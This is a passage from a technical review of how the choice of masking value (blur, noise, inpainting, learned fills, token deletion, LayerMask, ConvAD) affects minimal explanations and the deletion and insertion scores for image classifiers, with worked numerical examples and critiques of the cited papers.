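Some of this trade-off may come from the measures. Kang and colleagues found that unusual inputs produce weaker internal signals, which mean smaller logits. A fill could therefore score well on removal just because it is an unusual input, even if much of the original content remains. Training a second network on the masked images would help separate the two effects, because that network could classify the images well only if enough content had survived.

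### Blur, noise and patches from other photographs

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This destroys edges and fine texture but keeps broad areas of light and colour, which can be enough to reveal the class.

A minimal explanation also leaves out pixels that blurring doesn't change, because it omits any pixel equal to a fill fixed in advance, whether or not that fill is constant. Blurring the middle of a plain yellow panel on a school bus gives the same yellow, so a minimal explanation could never include that part of the panel, even if the network relied on the colour.

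Noise rarely matches the photograph, so it removes content more thoroughly, but it also adds a texture. Schlegel and Hänsch trained a flood-mapping network that classified this texture as water.

A patch from another photograph is realistic inside its borders, but it may not match its surroundings and may contain other objects. If it shows a duck, the masked image contains evidence for "duck". Averaging over many patches reduces the effect of each one but requires more masked images. With 100 patches per mask, the ranking stage in the ReX tutorial would need 110,600 masked images instead of 1,106.

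### Generated patches

An inpainting model is a generative model that fills a hole in an image with content that matches the rest. The result can look like an ordinary photograph, which should satisfy the second demand. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* and cite medical studies that paint healthy tissue over lesions.

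*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) compared several fills, including a generative one. With the generative fill, the explanation for a photograph of a fish highlighted part of the net around it, which an earlier method had missed. Agarwal and Nguyen's *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) added the inpainter DeepFill to LIME. The resulting method, LIME-G, tended to be more robust than ordinary LIME on the kinds of image that DeepFill could paint well.

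Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, replaced DeepFill with a newer inpainter, LaMa. They compared three versions of LIME on ImageNet photographs, using the network InceptionV3:

| | Mean colour of each segment | DeepFill | LaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from real photographs (FID, lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Crop score (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
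| Agreement between repeated runs (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

The crop score needs no fill, so it is a fairer test than most. The researchers cut out the smallest rectangle around the top-ranked segments, enlarged it and classified it. The score is the logarithm of the rectangle's share of the image minus the logarithm of the network's confidence. With natural logarithms, LaMa's gain of 0.19 over the mean colour is equivalent to a rectangle about 17% smaller at the same confidence. The gain is modest, since the scores of the 100 photographs varied by much more.

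FID compares the features of the masked images with those of real photographs. It shows that LaMa's images are realistic, but it doesn't measure whether anything was removed from them. An inpainter that perfectly rebuilt every hidden object would get an excellent FID even though it removed nothing.

LaMa sometimes rebuilt masked objects. In a photograph of three rose hips, the mask didn't quite cover the fruit, and LaMa reconstructed the fruit from the traces at the edges. When Lindl and colleagues widened the mask, LaMa painted background instead. In similar examples, a margin of eight pixels made the classifier's confidence fall sharply. But wider masks also cover parts of neighbouring segments, and a margin of three pixels gave the best average crop score.

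Lindl and colleagues tested LIME on a photograph of a sticking plaster. LIME never ranked the plaster first with any of their eight ways of choosing a flat colour, but it did with LaMa. They explain that LIME works poorly when the replacement colour is close to the original or when the outline of the masked segment reveals what was there.

Repeated runs agreed with each other slightly less when masked segments were filled by LaMa than when they were filled with the mean colour. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is partly because LaMa's fill for one segment depends on which other segments are masked. The same dependence would complicate minimal explanations, because restoring one pixel can change an inpainter's fill in the rest of the masked area, whereas with a constant fill it changes only that pixel.

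Inpainting would also be much harder in ReX, whose extraction step tests images that are almost entirely masked. An inpainter would have to generate nearly the whole photograph from the ladybird's 140 restored pixels, and could easily add evidence for some other class. The good results with LIME therefore may not hold for ReX.

### Snow replaced by more snow

A realistic fill can also put back the evidence the network uses. Picard and colleagues illustrate this by adapting an example from the paper that introduced LIME. Suppose a network labels a photograph "husky" only because of the snow in the background. If the mask covers the snow, an inpainter fills the gap with more snow, because that fits the rest of the picture. The network still outputs "husky", so the snow appears unimportant. If the mask covers the dog, the inpainter may paint snow there too, which adds to the evidence for "husky".

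A minimal explanation could then mislead a user. Suppose ReX keeps a patch of the dog with a little snow at its edge. The inpainter surrounds the patch with snow, the network outputs "husky", and the patch passes the sufficiency test. The explanation shows mostly dog, so a user would conclude that the network recognises dogs. A plain grey mask would work better here because it would remove the snow around the patch.

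Picard and colleagues conclude that a fill should not depend on the image, although they acknowledge that better image-dependent fills may be developed. Medical imaging may already be an exception, because an inpainter trained only on healthy tissue would be unlikely to redraw a masked tumour.

Results from methods like integrated gradients give this some support. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) used baselines that were generated counterfactuals, which are versions of the same image altered to belong to another class. Compared with a baseline of zeros, they reduced the importance assigned outside the annotated regions by up to 15% on pressure recordings and up to 8% on chest X-rays and brain scans. As with the stroke lesions, however, the annotations mark the disease, which may not be what the network uses.

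### Confidence that survives the mask

Before these results, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) had compared fills in a different way in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They masked random patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded how much confidence in the original class remained, averaged over masked fractions from none to all. They treat a high average as the sign of a reliable fill, because it suggests that the network can still use the visible part of the photograph. They tested five fills:

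- the average colour of the dataset
- a single colour drawn from those in the photograph
- the matching area of a random training photograph
- a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels inwards
- a diffusion model, which is a powerful but slow inpainter

Fills generated by the diffusion model preserved the most classifier confidence. Fills copied from training photographs lowered it steeply, even though they were real image content. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to the contradiction between the copied scene and the original one.

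The choice of fill mattered more than any other choice they examined, scoring 0.188 on their measure of variation, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for patch shape. Training also made a clear difference. Of two ResNet50 networks, the one with the more modern training recipe often kept its classification when flat patches covered much of the photograph. This supports the suggestion that training, as well as architecture, explains why the constants affected some of Chanchal and colleagues' networks more than others.

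The measure conflicts with the one in *Back to the Baseline*, where Picard and colleagues count a fall in the logits as success. Blücher and colleagues count surviving confidence as success, so an inpainter that rebuilt a hidden dog would do well on their measure and badly on Picard's.

Blücher and colleagues have a good reply to this, based on a vision transformer that can leave masked patches out of its input and so needs no fill. The network's remaining confidence was about the same whether the diffusion model filled the masked patches or they were left out, and its internal activations were similar too. If the diffusion model had mostly been rebuilding hidden objects, confidence should have been higher with its fills. This is fairly strong evidence that the diffusion model was a neutral fill for random patches on that network. The result doesn't cover the husky example, in which the mask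 hides all of the decisive evidence and the inpainter can restore it from the visible part of the picture.

### Learning masking values from interaction patterns

Inpainters produce images that look natural to people. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead look for masking values that the network treats as absence. They do this to calculate Shapley values, which divide a network's output among the parts of an input by averaging each part's effect over many combinations of the others. The paper is a later version of *Masked States*, which separated removing old patterns from introducing new ones.

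A pattern here is a set of parts that has an effect only when all of them are present, such as the forehead, eyes and beak of a bird. Write v(S) for the network's output when only the parts in S are unmasked. The effect of the pattern S is

U(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′), summed over every subset S′ of S

For two parts p and q, this is v({p, q}) − v({p}) − v({q}) + v(∅), which is how much the pair adds beyond the sum of what p and q each add alone.

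Ren and colleagues give an example that shows how a poor masking value creates patterns. Suppose the output is (p − 2)(q − 3), and the input has p = 3 and q = 4. The right masking values are 2 for p and 3 for q, because either one makes the product 0. The table compares them with a masking value of 1 for both:

| Parts kept | Output with 2 and 3 | Pattern effect | Output with 1 and 1 | Pattern effect |
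|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| p | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| q | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| p and q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Using the wrong masking values splits the single pattern found with the right ones into four. Ren and colleagues prove that, for a product like this one, m wrong values can produce up to 2^m patterns.

The minimal explanation also changes. If an output above 0.5 means class A, the right values give the explanation {p, q}. With the wrong values, the fully masked input already has an output of 2, so the explanation is empty.

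Because wrong values turn large patterns into many small ones, Ren and colleagues look for the masking values b that make small patterns as weak as possible:

minimise Σ |U(S)| over b, summed over many inputs and over every S with at most k parts

An image cut into 64 cells has 2^64 possible patterns, about 18 quintillion, so calculating this directly is impractical. The researchers instead restore one part at a time to a small set of others and measure how much the output changes. That change is the sum of the effects of a few small patterns. They then adjust the masking value b step by step to reduce these changes.

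In a linear classifier like the three-pixel one, restoring pixel i always changes the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). The total size of these changes is smallest when bᵢ is the median of that pixel across the training images, whatever the weights are. Learning therefore produces a median image here, and any advantage over that image must come from interactions between pixels. The method also needs many images, because with only one, the best bᵢ would be the pixel's own value and masking would do nothing.

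To compare fills, Ren and colleagues divided the strength of the patterns in masked images by their strength in the originals, after subtracting the part that pure noise produces. Lower is better. They used 20 images from each of two datasets:

| Dataset | Zero | Mean | Blur | Model of probable contents | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

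The mean was the best of the simple fills on MNIST but the worst on CIFAR-10. The learned values' lead is unsurprising because their training objective closely resembles the test.

Other tests were more independent. On 100 artificial functions whose correct masking values were known to be 0 or 1, at least 98% of the learned values were closer to the correct value than to the other, where guessing would give 50%. Ren and colleagues also built a decision tree for MNIST whose true Shapley values they could work out. The learned masking values gave correct results for 96.8% of these Shapley values, compared with 93.0% for zero and 92.9% for the mean. This gain is much smaller than the first table suggests. All the image tests used very small pictures, and Ren and colleagues list heavy computation as the method's shortcoming.

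### An image with no features

Picard and colleagues learn a whole image to use as a fill, aiming for one that makes the network's penultimate layer output 0 for every feature. The last layer multiplies the features by weights and adds a constant for each class, called the bias, so when every feature is 0, it outputs only the biases.

Changing pixels freely until the features vanish tends to produce unnatural, noise-like images. To avoid this, the researchers treat the image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. They fix the magnitudes r at the dataset's average and let the optimiser change only the phases φ:

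φ* = argmin ‖f(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)))‖²

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which sums the waves into an image, and f gives that image's penultimate features. The fill is the image F⁻¹(r e^(iφ*)), and each masked pixel takes the fill's value at the same position.

The constraint gives the fill a typical photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail, but doesn't make it look like a photograph, because the phases determine where the detail goes. Picard and colleagues made such fills for nine networks and found that they differed greatly with the architecture, training data and training method. A fill that contains no features for one network may therefore contain many for another.

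They report a better trade-off than with any of the eleven existing fills, with more information removed and a smaller distance from the training data. However, they show the improvement only in a plot and do not quantify it.

The distance measure also favours this fill. If all features are 0, the distance to the nearest training image is the length of the shortest training feature vector. Suppose two training images have the features (3, 0) and (0, 4). They are 5 apart, but an image with the features (0, 0) is 3 from the nearer one. An image whose features are all 0 can therefore count as more typical than a real photograph. Partly masked images, where the fill sits next to real content and the features are no longer 0, would provide more useful evidence.

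When the fill covers the whole image, the network is designed to output the class with the largest bias, which has the side effect that every photograph of that class has an empty minimal explanation. This affects one class in 1,000 on ImageNet, but one of the two classes in a network that sorts scans into "healthy" and "tumour".

The optimiser may also stop at an image whose features are small but not 0. The problem is non-convex, so, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge, the optimiser may not find the best solution.

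### Choosing a fill for each concept

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automatically chooses among seven existing fills: black, white, ImageNet grey, blur, noise, blurred noise and hue reversal. Its method measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user names, such as "smiling". It uses SigLIP, a separate model that represents images and text as vectors, to find 50 images that match the concept. In each image, it masks the patches most similar to the concept, usually about 7% of the area.

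If a fill removes the concept and nothing else, the difference between the original image's vector and the masked image's vector should point in the direction of the concept. The method therefore picks the fill f with the highest value of

cos(e(x) − e(x_f), v_c)

where e(x) is SigLIP's vector for the original image, e(x_f) is its vector for the masked image, and v_c is the concept's vector. The concept's score for the image is the resulting fall in the explained network's confidence.

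Tokas and colleagues compared the scores for three networks with reference scores, which they obtained by painting annotated regions black. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.62 on photographs of faces and 0.26 to 0.34 on objects and scenes. The best competing method for each network reached 0.21 to 0.32 on faces and 0.17 to 0.21 on objects and scenes. The reference scores favour a method that also masks regions.

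To answer this objection, they ran a second experiment without masked reference scores. They marked a growing share of the training images with coloured blocks that revealed the class, so the networks came to rely less on real concepts. The method's scores tracked this change with correlations of 0.82 and 0.85 on the two datasets, and no competing method tracked it consistently on both.

These results support the method as a whole but not the selection rule in particular, because the experiments don't compare the rule with using a single fill throughout. The experiments vary the vision-language model, the number of images, the size of the masked area and the wording of the prompt.

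The rule also doesn't account for how far the vector moves. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, 0), blurring moves the image's vector by (0.1, 0), and black moves it by (2, 1). The cosine is 1 for blur and 0.89 for black, so the rule selects blur, although black moves the vector twenty times as far in the concept's direction. A weak fill could make an important concept seem unimportant. Different concepts can also get different fills, so a ranking of concepts partly reflects the fills.

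### Costs, and the test that is missing

The learned fills of Ren and colleagues and of Picard and colleagues require access to the network's internals, because learning them involves measuring how each change in the fill affects the layers. They therefore cannot be used with a classifier that returns only its output, although ReX can otherwise explain such a classifier. They also have to be learned again for each network. Once they are learned, applying them takes as little computation as applying a constant.

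Inpainting, by contrast, needs only the network's output but adds time to every masked image, about 8 milliseconds with LaMa in the tests by Lindl and colleagues, and far more with a diffusion model. *Hide and Seek* also needs only the network's output. On one graphics processor it took 238 seconds in total, of which 6 depended on the network being explained. Both approaches use a second model, whose errors can end up in the explanation. For example, SigLIP might fail to detect a smile in a masked photograph even though the explained network still responds to one.

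The evidence on learned masking values for minimal explanations is all indirect. Ren and colleagues tested Shapley values, Picard and colleagues tested scores for ranking explanation methods, and Tokas and colleagues tested named concepts. Chanchal and colleagues compared four constants and several methods without a masking value, but no learned values. In their 2026 work on medical images, Kelly and colleagues still define a minimal explanation with a predefined masking value.

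A direct test would be easy on a network whose internals are available. ReX would run on the same photographs with the same random cuts, once each with zero, the mean and a learned fill as the masking value, and the resulting explanations would be pasted onto solid colours and photographs. If the learned fill adds less evidence of its own than the constants do, its explanations should be more robust than theirs at the same size.

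## Removing the masked area inside the network

Even a learned fill gives the network something to process in the masked area. Another approach blocks signals from the masked area as they pass through the network, leaving the image itself unchanged.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

Removing the masked area is simplest in a vision transformer, and Jain and colleagues describe how to do it. The network cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a user can delete the tokens for the masked squares and pass on the rest. If a mask covers only part of a square, Jain and colleagues delete the whole token, which removes slightly more of the image than the mask covers.

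Removing the masked area inside the network leaves no masking colour to choose, so LIME's explanations can't vary with it. The test that had failed on ResNet-50 also worked on the transformer. Removing the squares that LIME ranked highest for the transformer changed its predictions faster than following any of the other three rankings, including the random one.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, delete one token at a time to find networks that rely on the background. They argue that deletion makes the token truly absent and keeps the input within the range that the model naturally handles. That is plausible when one token in 196 is deleted, but a sufficiency test may delete 190, and a network trained on complete photographs has probably never processed an input of only six tokens. The positions of the remaining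 tokens also reveal the shape of the mask.

Deleting tokens changes the weights on the tokens that remain. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from all tokens, including itself, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the classification token places 30% of its attention on itself and splits the other 70% evenly among 196 patches. If only 20 patches remain and nothing else changes, its attention to itself rises to 81% and its attention to the patches falls to 19%.

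In models that process image tokens together with text, *CAR* (2026) corrects a related shift by raising the attention paid to the remaining image tokens. Restoring more of the lost attention didn't always help. On questions about images, accuracy was 0.4 points lower with the correction that restored the most attention than with no correction.

### LayerMask

A convolutional network can't skip positions in this way, because its filters need a number at every position they cover. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) presents a workaround, now known as LayerMask, that passes the mask through the network alongside the image. Before each convolution, LayerMask erases the masked positions and extends the kept area outwards a little, giving each new position the average of its known neighbours. After the convolution, it counts an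 output position as kept if at least one input under the filter was kept. Near the end, where the network averages each feature over the whole image, LayerMask averages only over the kept positions.

The neighbour averages are there to prevent false edges. With zeros in their place, filters that detect edges responded strongly along the border of the mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi tracked ResNet-50's accuracy as they removed more and more of each photograph, and computed the area under the curve:

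- 0.39 with black
- 0.44 with grey
- 0.45 with LayerMask using zeros
- 0.56 with LayerMask using neighbour averages

Most of the gain over grey therefore depended on the treatment of the border.

LayerMask also reveals less about the outline of a hidden object. A hole shaped like sunglasses can lead a network to predict "sunglasses". To measure this effect, the researchers covered objects with masks of exactly the same shape, then cut each mask into four pieces and rearranged them. LayerMask gave lower accuracy than black or grey when the outline was intact and higher accuracy when it was broken up, so the network relied least on the outline with LayerMask.

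Plain grey did better than LayerMask on networks trained on images with grey patches, which suggests that a fill used in training can disturb a network less than an attempt to use no fill. With random squares removed, the area for a ResNet-50 trained this way was 0.72 with grey and 0.61 with LayerMask. For EfficientNet, it was 0.66 with grey and 0.56 with LayerMask.

### How ConvAD works

ConvAD, the method that Chanchal and colleagues compared with the four constants, also carries a mask through a convolutional network. It needs no retraining and works as follows:

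1. The network receives the photograph and a mask with 1 for each kept pixel and 0 for each masked one.
2. Each convolution runs as usual. In parallel, ConvAD slides a second filter of the same size over the mask. For an m by n filter, every weight is 1/(mn), so the result is the share of unmasked inputs behind each activation, meaning each number that the convolution outputs.
3. If the share is above a threshold τ, the activation stays on. Otherwise ConvAD marks it as off.
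4. At the next checkpoint, ConvAD sets every activation marked as off to zero.
5. The updated mask goes on to the next convolution, and the steps repeat.

A checkpoint comes after any normalisation and just before the next convolution, because normalisation can make a zero nonzero again. Layers that change the grid size, such as pooling, have a checkpoint before and after them.

Chanchal and colleagues set τ to 0 in all their experiments, so ConvAD turns off an activation only if all its inputs are masked. LayerMask updates its mask by the same rule. The main difference is that ConvAD leaves zeros next to the kept area, where LayerMask puts averages of neighbouring values.

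ReX searches as before but gives the network a photograph and a mask instead of a painted image. It returned the head and horns of the ibex, which it had missed with each of the four constants.

### One convolution at the edge of a mask

A simple example has six columns of pixels, and every row is the same. The first three columns, with brightness 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, are masked. The other three are kept, and all have brightness 0.8. A 3 by 3 filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row detects vertical edges. Its output is three times the brightness difference between its right and left columns.

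| Filter centred on | Share unmasked | Output | After checkpoint (τ = 0) | Masked pixels set to 0 first | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column 3 | 3/9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Column 4 | 6/9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Column 5 | 9/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ConvAD removes the activation at column 2, but those at columns 3 and 4 still depend on pixels that the mask should hide. Chanchal and colleagues call this leakage. Their algorithm, as printed, gives the complete photograph to the first convolution, so the original pixels leak. Setting the masked pixels to 0 beforehand would stop the leak but produce a stronger false edge. Later convolutions do produce false edges, because the checkpoints have already put zeros in the masked area.

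A higher τ helps only partly. At 0.5, column 3 turns off but column 4 stays on, even though a third of its inputs are masked. At 0.7, column 4 also turns off, although its own pixels are kept. Over many layers, this would shrink the kept area, which is why Balasubramanian and Feizi chose not to discard the outputs at the edge.

ResNet-50's first filter covers 7 by 7 pixels and moves two pixels at a time, so a single kept pixel can let in content from a surrounding square of up to 13 by 13 pixels. This leak is worst when the kept pixels are scattered, a case that Chanchal and colleagues also identify as a problem.

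### What the theorem guarantees

Chanchal and colleagues prove that ConvAD leaves the network's output unchanged when nothing is masked. The mask is then all ones, so for a 3 by 3 filter the unmasked share behind each activation is nine times 1/9, or 1. This is above τ, so every activation stays on at every checkpoint.

They take this as proof that ConvAD doesn't change how the network makes its decisions. But the theorem covers only the unmasked image, and masking with grey has the same property, because a mask that hides nothing adds no grey. Evidence that ConvAD is better than masking with a constant value therefore has to come from experiments on masked images.

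### More robust and larger

Chanchal and colleagues report that, in robustness on other backgrounds, ConvAD's explanations outperformed those from the best masking values by 30 to 40% at all confidence thresholds. They were also larger in most cases. With ReX on ImageNet-1k and a confidence threshold γ of 0.9, the average explanation covered these percentages of the image:

| Network | Zero | Largest of the four constants | LayerMask | ConvAD |
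|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.97 | 21.84 | 7.66 | 23.78 |
| RegNetY | 6.29 | 10.16 | 15.11 | 15.92 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 17.40 | 18.54 | 19.21 | 26.70 |

The larger size of ConvAD's explanations probably accounts for some of the gain in robustness. They were 9% larger than those from the largest constant on ResNet-50, 44% larger on EfficientNet-V2 and 57% larger on RegNetY. An earlier version of the paper describes the gain as most prominent on EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY.

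Size can't account for all of the difference in robustness, because on RegNetY, LayerMask's explanations were nearly as large as ConvAD's but much less robust. Leakage can't have helped ConvAD in this test either, because the researchers pasted only the explanation's own pixels onto each background, which removed any content that had leaked in during the search.

LayerMask's results on ResNet-50 need more caution. With LIME's ranking, LayerMask's explanations averaged 4.70% of the image at every threshold from 0 to 0.9, although a stricter threshold should normally require more pixels. The averages may cover only the few photographs for which the search succeeded. On ResNet-50, ConvAD found explanations within a given range of confidence about twice as often as LayerMask.

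### Low overlap with the constants

ConvAD's explanations often consist of different pixels from those that the constants give. These are the average Dice scores for ReX on ImageNet-1k:

| Network | Among the four constants | Between ConvAD and the constants |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| RegNetY | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Part of the gap comes from the size of the explanations. On PASCAL-VOC, RegNetY's Grad-CAM explanations with ConvAD and with the constants had an overlap of 0.07. Grad-CAM's explanations are nested, so the score is low only because the explanations needed 43.68% of the image with ConvAD and 2 to 3.5% with the constants.

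For ReX on RegNetY, the difference in size between the explanations doesn't fully explain their low overlap. At a γ of 0.9, the explanations cover on average 6.29% and 15.92% of the image. If the smaller lay completely inside the larger, the overlap score would be about 0.57. At a γ of 0, the averages are 1.83% and 7.69%, and the score would still be 0.38. The measured score of 0.23 is lower than both, so the explanations probably differ in position too.

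Low overlap between the explanations shows that the masking method matters, but not which explanation is closer to what the network does with the complete photograph. The ibex's head is a more convincing explanation than a patch of ground, but a network can rely on the ground. A fairer test would use networks trained to depend on a known part of the image and check which method finds it.

### Is zero just another masking value?

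Chanchal and colleagues tried only zero as the value for the activations, so their experiments don't show whether ConvAD removes the choice of masking value or only moves it to the activations. The steps of the algorithm suggest that the choice only moves.

The next convolution processes a zero like any other number. In many networks, activations can't be negative, and a zero means that a filter didn't detect its pattern. Suppose one unit detects sky, with an average activation of 0.5, and a unit in the next layer outputs 1 minus twice the first unit's activation, or 0 if the result is negative. When the first unit has its average activation, the second outputs 0. If ConvAD sets the first unit to 0 near the edge of the mask, the second outputs 1. The zero therefore counts as evidence that there is no sky, when masking should provide no evidence about sky.

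Where zero falls in the range of activations also depends on the network. Zero is the lowest possible value in a layer without negative activations, but some layers of EfficientNet-V2 produce both positive and negative activations, so zero is an intermediate value there.

When every pixel is masked, all the activations before the final average are zero, so the last layer outputs only its bias terms. *Back to the Baseline* instead learns an image meant to produce the same state. As a side effect, both this method and ConvAD give empty explanations for one class.

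The final average may also explain why ConvAD needs so many pixels. Suppose 10 of 49 positions are on and a feature has the value 4 at each of them. LayerMask averages over only those 10 positions and gets 4. ConvAD's published steps don't include this correction, so it would average over all 49 and get 40/49, or about 0.8. The weaker signal should lower the network's confidence, so the search would have to restore more pixels to reach a high threshold.

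Researchers who switch off parts of language models must also choose a replacement value, and they disagree about using zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for internal activations and lists alternatives, including the average activation and a constant chosen to harm the model's performance least. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a method that switches off one component of GPT-2-small at a time scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with averages, though the paper's own method was stable across replacements. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that nearly any change to an internal component produces a combination of activations that would almost never occur otherwise.

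The most relevant experiment for ConvAD supports masking with zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) replaced growing numbers of activations in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and zeros damaged performance significantly less than averages did. Those networks were trained on small images, and a value that does less damage isn't necessarily neutral, but the result makes zero a reasonable default for this type of network.

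ConvAD still has the practical advantage that the user doesn't have to choose a colour, which might resemble an object. However, like the learned fills, it needs access to the network's internals.

### Transformers in 2026

ConvAD works only on convolutional networks. Chanchal and colleagues leave transformers to future work, although they expect the extension to be straightforward. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026), the closest work of that year, instead looks for minimal sufficient sets of internal units in both kinds of network. A unit is one filter's output over the whole image in a convolutional network, and a patch token entering the last block of layers in a transformer.

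The method sets groups of units to zero and removes any group whose absence leaves the predicted class unchanged. When it can't remove any large group, it tries smaller ones. The search stops when removing any single remaining unit would change the class. This stopping condition is weaker than the minimality condition for pixel sets. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks, including two transformers, the method did better than seven related tools in 15 of 18 comparisons.

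Khadka and colleagues regard zero as a natural reference value inside a network and say that, once the other patches are zeroed, the last attention layer operates only on the selected ones. But a zeroed token can still receive attention, unlike a deleted one. Suppose 10 patches remain with an attention score of 2 each, and the 186 zeroed ones have a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the zeroed tokens would receive about 72% of the attention given to patches.

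Intervening so late also leaves the content of the masked area in other tokens, because every earlier attention layer has mixed information between patches. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found that the patch tokens most similar to the classification token came mostly from the background. Masking those patches in the photograph itself barely affected accuracy, even when they made up more than half of the image. The paper concludes that information about the object had spread into the background tokens. An explanation based on the last block could therefore point to a patch of background whose token carries information about the ibex.

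## How the masking value changes the scores used to judge explanations

Grad-CAM makes its saliency map without a masking value, but researchers usually judge such a map by masking the image in the order the map gives. The two most common scores of this kind, deletion and insertion, therefore need a masking value of their own. That value can change which explanation method scores best, even if none of the methods used it.

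### Deletion and insertion step by step

The deletion test replaces an image's pixels with the masking value, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and tracks the classifier's confidence in the original class. If the explanation ranks the pixels that most affect this confidence first, confidence falls early, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. The insertion test starts with an image made only of the masking value and restores the original pixels in the same order. Confidence should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

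Suppose a map ranks the four quarters of a photograph, and the network's confidence changes as follows:

| Quarters replaced or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.215 |
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of 0.25 × (0.80/2 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02/2) = 0.215. The insertion score equals the deletion score of the reversed ranking, because removing the lowest-ranked quarters first produces the same images as insertion, in the opposite order.

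Every image except the complete photograph contains the fill. One end of each curve is the network's confidence in the original class when the image is all fill, which is 0.02 here. If that confidence were 0.50, every deletion curve would end at 0.50, however good the ranking.

A minimal explanation is an unranked set of pixels, so Chockler and colleagues score the responsibility map from which ReX extracts the set. They also divide each curve by the classifier's confidence on the complete photograph. This makes photographs easier to compare, but the area under the insertion curve can exceed 1 because the classifier is sometimes more confident on a partly restored photograph than on the complete one.

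### When the score and the explanation share a fill

LIME and ReX rank pixels by masking them. Scoring the ranking with the same masking value largely repeats the test that produced it.

Blücher and colleagues measured how much this helps. They cut photographs into 25 segments, computed Shapley values for the segments with four different fills, and scored each resulting explanation using each fill. Their score combines deletion and insertion, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 as the theoretical maximum.

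When the score filled masked pixels with the dataset's mean colour, Shapley values computed with that colour ranked first, and those computed with an algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels ranked last, 0.044 behind. When the score used the extending algorithm instead, Shapley values computed with that algorithm ranked first, and those computed with the mean colour ranked last, 0.070 behind. In every case, Shapley values computed with the same fill as the score were the best or within 0.002 of the best.

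Blücher and colleagues find the result reassuring because even the worst mismatched Shapley values scored 0.40, while the best alternative method scored 0.35. That is a fair defence for comparing methods, but it doesn't help with comparing masking values, where the differences are about as large as the advantage from matching. A researcher who uses grey masking to score explanations will tend to find that grey masking also produces the best ones.

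### The best ranking for a linear classifier

The advantage of a matching fill is exact for a linear classifier, whose output is f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ plus a constant. *Back to the Baseline* works out which rankings get the lowest possible deletion score for this classifier.

With a zero fill, removing pixel i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. If the photograph has d pixels, the first pixel to go is missing from all d masked images, the second from d − 1 of them, and the last from only one. Write cₖ for the value of wᵢxᵢ at the k-th pixel removed. The sum of the outputs is then

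Deletion = d·f(x) − [d·c₁ + (d − 1)·c₂ + … + 1·c_d]

The bracket is largest when the largest c gets the largest multiplier, so the best ranking runs from the highest wᵢxᵢ to the lowest. Four methods produce this ranking:

- gradient-times-input, which multiplies each pixel by the output's sensitivity to it
- integrated gradients with a black baseline
- occlusion with a zero fill
- RISE, which averages the output over many random masks that keep the pixel, and here gives half of wᵢxᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every pixel

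The same argument works for any constant fill value b. The best ranking is then by wᵢ(xᵢ − b), which occlusion and integrated gradients produce if they also use b. Gradient-times-input has no setting for b, so it is generally best only when the score uses zero. For a linear classifier, a deletion score with fill b therefore partly measures whether the explanation used b.

The paper's second result covers removal by noise, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the pixel. The output then changes by wᵢ times that number, regardless of the pixel's own value, so the best ranking depends only on the weights. The paper concludes that the best methods are plain gradients, often called saliency, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. In a linear classifier, both return wᵢ.

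That conclusion is backwards, however. The noise averages +0.5, so removing a pixel raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average, and removing the pixels with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. Ranking the largest weights first is best only if the noise has a negative average.

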